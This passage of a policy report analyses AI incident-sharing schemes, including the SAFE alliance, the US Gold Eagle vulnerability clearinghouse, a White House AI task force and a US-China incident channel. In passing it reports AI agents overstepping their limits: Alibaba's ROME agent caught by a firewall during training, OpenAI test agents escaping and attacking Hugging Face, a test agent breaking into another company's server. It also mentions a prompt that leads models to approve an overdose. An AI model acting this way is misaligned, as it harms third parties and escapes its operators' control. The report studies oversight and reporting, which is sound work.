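SAFE's founders could influence the whole field by deciding what counts as an incident and which evidence matters. Accascina compares this with the early years of ICANN, the private body that coordinates internet names and addresses, which came out of a process the US government began in 1998. He argues that ICANN gained the international legitimacy it needed only in 2016, when the United States gave up its special role. He wants other countries and public bodies to help define SAFE's categories from the start, without seeing confidential reports. One candidate is the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy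 countries, which already monitors AI incidents.

The founders also have commercial interests. Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products, and Nvidia offers software that restricts what agents can do. All three could gain if SAFE recommended the kind of control they supply. Under the draft, no single vendor or industry segment would control the findings. This principle is sound, but TinyFish notes that SAFE doesn't yet have a governance structure to enforce it.

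SAFE might withhold a finding for safety reasons, and a company could try to hide an embarrassing finding by claiming it was unsafe to publish. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public by default. Any exception would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe. This proposal follows NASA's practice and would also help developers outside the alliance, who may be making the same mistakes.

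### The problem of silence

Flores points out that an AI exchange has no equivalent of the radar that can reveal a pilot's unreported violation. His example is ROME, an AI agent that Alibaba was training. A cloud firewall detected the agent's activity, and the team at first suspected an ordinary security problem. They then traced the activity to their own agent by comparing the firewall's records with the training records. Flores says the case appeared as an anecdote in a long research paper and got no press coverage for months.

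Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record. Such a record would be useful, but it wouldn't include incidents that companies chose not to report. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers.

SAFE could estimate part of what it was missing, because its members would include possible victims as well as companies that run AI agents. Suppose that operators report a break-ins, victims report v, and m appear on both lists. If the two groups report independently, the total number is roughly

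N = av / m.

In a made-up example, operators report 30 break-ins and victims report 20, with 12 on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. SAFE knows of 38 different break-ins, so about 12 went unreported. The true number would probably be higher, because serious break-ins are more likely to appear on both lists.

This method can't find near misses that affected nobody, or faults like the original overdoses. It also works badly when victims notice nothing, as happened in Anthropic's cases. To find such events, SAFE would need independent auditors to examine a random sample of members' test records. SAFE's rule on preserving evidence would make those audits possible if it applied to all tests, not just those a company already considered incidents.

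### What has happened since August

In early September the alliance moved from Nvidia's leadership to the Linux Foundation. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, welcomed the change because he had found one company's control "a little troubling". The Linux Foundation (2026) formally announced the move on 14 September. After the move, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

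At a conference in Prague in October, Weatherford was asked whether members would share information with rivals. According to Tech.eu, he accepted that companies would ask whether sharing was in their interest, but pointed to the large number of participants and the "hundreds and hundreds" more waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. Membership is poor evidence that a company is willing to report, because it can join to contribute software. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026), which announced that the software company had joined on 19 October, does not mention SAFE. Neither Tech.eu nor GitLab mentions a revised draft or a launch date.

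Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, has warned that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else, InfoCom reported.

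If the new body also collected incident reports, many victims and developers would belong to different exchanges. Microsoft and Amazon could share lessons between the Forum and the alliance, but the Forum's nine permitted uses don't include passing a finding to another exchange.

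## Gold Eagle: the US clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found by AI

Gold Eagle is a US government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, especially those that AI models find. It receives reports, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to people who can fix the software. The White House launched it on 14 July 2026 under Executive Order 14409, and companies choose whether to take part. Gold Eagle differs from SAFE, which would collect reports of what AI agents did wrong.

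### Too many findings, too few repairs

Anthropic's Mythos model found 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in one month of screening, according to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*. The screening was part of Project Glasswing, a coalition of companies to which Anthropic gave early access to the model. Anthropic said some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for decades. The 10,000 figure is second-hand, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

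Attackers also have help from AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the security company Mandiant found in March 2026 that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit. Volunteers who maintain open-source software do much of the repair work, and they say that AI-generated reports have overwhelmed them. Some of the reports are accurate, which adds to the work because maintainers can't simply discard them.

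Duplicates waste much of this effort. If 20 companies scan the same communications library and each has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, the library's maintainer can expect 12 reports of it. If all 20 companies used a clearinghouse, it could send the maintainer a single report. It could also ask some of the companies to scan a different library, which officials call "deconflicting" the scans.

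### Who runs it and who takes part

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The clearinghouse launched publicly 12 days after that deadline, when it was already taking reports. The White House (2026) named the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as the agencies involved, and said they were using existing authorities and resources.

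The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The government may have chosen the Treasury partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

Officials have described the private participants only as open-source partners, critical infrastructure companies and industry. Anthropic has said it would take part, and an official said the work would use closed models including Mythos. Without a list of members, a software maker can't tell which competitors might see a report about its product.

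### One report, from intake to disclosure

Suppose an AI developer's model scans the library inside the infusion pump and finds the flaw that lets an outsider change a dose. The same scan also reports 500 possible flaws in other products.

The developer can send the whole batch to Gold Eagle. Someone who finds a single flaw by ordinary means should still use VINCE, the platform for coordinated disclosure. According to early accounts, the clearinghouse received reports through VINCE, but in August CISA described Gold Eagle as software that screens large volumes of reports before they become cases in VINCE.

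Gold Eagle next confirms that each reported flaw is real and combines reports of the same flaw. A case is then opened in VINCE for each report that meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The agencies have not published the standard of evidence that a report must meet.

They also haven't published how they rank reports. CISA and CERT/CC already share a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. An analyst answers a set of questions, including whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control the attacker would gain, and what would happen to the public. The answers lead to a recommended level of urgency rather than a score. The pump flaw would rank high for harm to the public, but low for exploitation until somebody used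 it.

The library's author then has to write a patch. A senior official told reporters that a team of industry and government engineers would help set priorities and fix flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The pump's maker and any other company whose product contains the library must add the patch to their own software. At launch, officials were still building a system to tell these companies about flaws without leaking the details.

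The last step is publication. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA gives users time to protect themselves, then publishes an advisory and a record in the CVE catalogue. If the library's author doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA can apply the same 45-day limit as CERT/CC.

On 17 September, two months after the launch, CISA opened VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself, to replace the VINCE platform (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). According to the CERT Coordination Center's (CERT/CC) *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, reporters must submit all reports meant for CISA through VINCE-NT after 17 November. They can still contact CERT/CC through VINCE.

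### What a company has to settle first

A company considering taking part has to work out most of the legal terms for itself. Two weeks after the launch, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, noted that the administration had published no guidance on how to join or what confidentiality rules would apply.

#### Liability

Gold Eagle depends on CISA 2015, the information-sharing law that was due to expire on 11 December 2026. A senior official said at the launch that without a renewal, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". When a company shares information with the government, the law generally shields it from liability only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's channel. The law firm K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform would qualify.

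VINCE-NT should reduce this doubt, because CISA is part of the department and now runs the platform. Some doubt remains, because the department may not treat VINCE-NT as part of its official process for receiving indicators.

The law firm Wiley Rein suggests in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that a contract governing participation could also give companies some protection. K&L Gates points to the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, under which the Department of Homeland Security shields qualifying submissions from freedom-of-information requests and regulatory use. The law behind the programme also restricts the direct use of good-faith submissions in civil lawsuits. But a plaintiff could still seek the company's own records, so the problem with discovery remains.

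#### Confidentiality

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which built VINCE, is a federally funded research centre. Such centres must be independent and generally may not compete with private companies. K&L Gates considers this a good structure for holding companies' secrets, though the institute must also disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, the Defense Department. Moving cases to VINCE-NT gives companies a clearer link to the government but reduces the benefit of an independent custodian.

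Companies may also worry that the government will exploit a flaw instead of fixing it, especially since the order gives the NSA a consulting role. CISA states that vulnerabilities reported through its disclosure programme do not go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to keep a flaw secret. CISA wrote this before Gold Eagle existed. The assurance should cover reports that become disclosure cases, but it is less clear whether it covers the others. A short public statement from the Treasury and the NSA could settle that question.

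#### Other companies' data

A developer may have found the pump flaw while scanning a hospital's systems under a confidentiality agreement. Reporting the flaw could reveal the hospital's software, the library's private code or details of a customer. CISA 2015 leaves existing contracts in force, so the developer should get the hospital's permission to report flaws before the scan begins.

Timing can cause another conflict. The developer may have promised the library's author a 90-day embargo, while Gold Eagle's staff might want to warn hospitals sooner, so the parties need to agree on who sets the date. Sending the flaw to Gold Eagle also doesn't replace reporting an incident, so a company under active attack still reports it through the existing channels.

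### Can the clearinghouse keep up?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could provide real value by validating reports, combining duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected. But she said CERT/CC lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months.

In a made-up example, 10,000 findings arrive each month, as in Project Glasswing. Of these, 40% are duplicates, a quarter of the rest are wrong, and a tenth of those that remain need national coordination, which leaves 450 cases a month. If analysts can open only 300, the backlog grows by 150 a month. After six months it reaches 900, and the average new case waits three months.

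This queue forms even after software removes the duplicates and errors. Another forms when the cases reach the maintainers, who have to write the patches. Ranking cases by urgency moves the pump flaw to the front, but less urgent flaws then wait longer.

Officials accept that nobody can fix every vulnerability. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August. CISA has also promised new tools as the number of reports grows, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. These are sensible ways to sort reports, but they don't provide more people to repair software.

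#### The burden on maintainers

At the launch, a White House official promised open-source maintainers the administration's "full support". But the order only directs the budget office to look for grants that could go to applicants developing AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities, and it gives no similar instruction for repairing them. More detection without more repair would add to the maintainers' backlogs. Tyler Fordham of the software company Dark Wolf told TechTarget that Gold Eagle would have to support and fund defenders to succeed.

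Industry experts disagree about how much maintainers need help with false reports. Several told TechTarget that unvalidated findings would make the problem worse. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, thinks this worry is already a little out of date because organisations have become better at separating real flaws from mistakes by AI. If he is right, Gold Eagle will be most useful for ranking flaws and helping users install patches. Lorenc also thinks government has an important role in telling people what action to take. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, where appropriate.

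#### Overlap and trust

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, sees no need for the government to step in. Companies had already started several similar projects: Akrites at the Linux Foundation, Athena at Chainguard, and Lightwell at IBM and Red Hat. CISA says that Gold Eagle supplements such efforts. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell security services, so they have an interest in how much of this work the government does. But their concern about overlap is reasonable, because a maintainer gains little from receiving reports of the same flaw from four clearinghouses.

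The government has information that the private projects lack, including intelligence on which industries hostile states plan to attack. That could justify a federal role in ranking flaws even if companies do most of the scanning. Moussouris expects researchers elsewhere to keep scanning whatever they like, and thinks the more realistic goal is to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

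She is also among the experts who object to the Treasury leading the clearinghouse. Researchers have trusted CERT/CC for decades and have working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury has neither that history nor experience coordinating disclosure. Stamos would rather rebuild CISA, which the administration has cut heavily. Because CISA manages VINCE-NT, researchers will deal mainly with CISA, which partly answers the objection, but the Treasury still manages the clearinghouse as a whole.

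A large collection of unrepaired flaws would also attract spies and criminals. FLARE-AI avoids this danger by keeping no central store of reports, but a clearinghouse has to keep earlier reports to check new ones for duplicates. It could limit the damage from a breach by storing technical details separately from the basic record and deleting attack code after validation. Officials haven't said whether Gold Eagle does either.

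#### No published results

As of mid-November 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published any results. The launch statement gave no figures for reports, repairs or participants, so no published evidence yet supports the claims of unprecedented speed. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

Better measures of Gold Eagle's performance would be the share of duplicates removed, the time from report to patch, and the time until most users have installed the patch. The agencies could publish all three without revealing an unrepaired flaw. A count of reports would not be enough, because one contributor can inflate it. The government's older service for sharing threat indicators once grew sharply because a single contributor sent millions of items.

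### What Gold Eagle leaves out

The order directs the clearinghouse to deal with software vulnerabilities. AI products can contain them, and CISA's disclosure programme lists AI among the technologies it covers. But much of the dangerous behaviour that AI developers find is not a software vulnerability. The last column below is a judgement about which of three proposed bodies would suit each finding.

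| Finding | Would Gold Eagle take it? | Proposed body that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| A library flaw lets an outsider change a dose | Yes | None needed |
| A prompt makes several models approve an overdose | Doubtful, unless it defeats a security control | AI-ISAC |
| The pump agent gives overdoses in 3 of 400 tests | No | Federal AI incident hub |
| A test agent breaks into another company's server | Only the flaw it used | Federal AI incident hub |
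| A hostile group uses AI to attack several hospitals | Only the flaws it used | AI threat fusion centre |

An AI-ISAC would be an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, like those banks and hospitals already have. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information on AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It could bring hospitals and pump makers into the same exchange as AI developers, which the Frontier Model Forum does not. But CISA 2015 would still protect members only when they share material that fits the law's definitions, so sharing reports of the original overdoses would remain a problem even if the centre accepted them.

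A federal AI incident hub would collect reports of what AI systems did, whether or not an attacker was involved. Staff could compare a pump maker's report with one from a company that uses the same model to control ventilators. The hub's rules would have to cover hazards found in isolated tests for this to work. But if the hub accepted every failed test, it would soon have Gold Eagle's problem of too many reports.

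A threat fusion centre would combine intelligence, police and company records to identify who is using AI in attacks and how. The name comes from the centres that US states set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to share information among police and other agencies. Secret intelligence could reveal an attack campaign that no single hospital can see. But using it would make the centre's work harder to publish, and a company might hesitate to describe its own model's failure to an office that includes investigators.

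Of the three, the incident hub would help most with fatal anomalies that don't involve an attacker. It wouldn't require a new agency, because Gold Eagle's intake software could pass reports about model behaviour to CAISI, whose staff test AI models. CAISI would then need people to examine the reports, and Congress would need to protect the companies that send them.

### The White House task force

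President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that its job includes coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. It has subcommittees on coordination with infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

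CISA is not on the task force, although it runs the disclosure platform that Gold Eagle relies on. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, does attend, which gives the task force one link to the clearinghouse.

After its first meeting, the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By its 12 November meeting, the task force had shifted its emphasis to incentives. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, members discussed how to get infrastructure companies to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences.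 They also discussed national standards for AI developers' reports of safety incidents.

An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The limit, which could be extended, was meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. The recommendation did not create a new legal protection. Companies will probably want the terms in writing, because Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson sits on the task force while his agency examines AI companies over product safety.

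The design of such a limit matters more than its length. In the worked example from the first section, a company gained 4 by reporting and lost 6. If fines make up 1 of the 6, waiving them for companies that report cuts the loss to 5, which is still more than the gain, so the company stays silent. If agencies waive fines for every incident, reported or not, they also reduce the loss from being caught in a cover-up. If that loss falls from 10 to 8 and the chance of exposure is 30%, the gain from reporting drops from 4 to 3.4. Agencies should therefore offer the waiver only to companies that report, as the FAA does for pilots. The waiver would still not stop private lawsuits, and a company might doubt that the promise would last as long as the investigation.

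### The channel between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a broader "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

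The channel serves a different purpose from Gold Eagle. For four days in July, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not who was responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital or ministry, officials might have suspected a deliberate attack by the United States. If China believed it, a quick message through the channel explaining that the agents had escaped from a company's test could have prevented retaliation.

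The US government could send that message only if it knew about the escape. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until nine days after it began, and no federal law specifically requires AI developers to tell the government when their agents break into someone else's system. In China, the obstacle is disclosure rules that restrict what companies can tell foreigners about vulnerabilities, so most warnings would have to come from the Chinese government.
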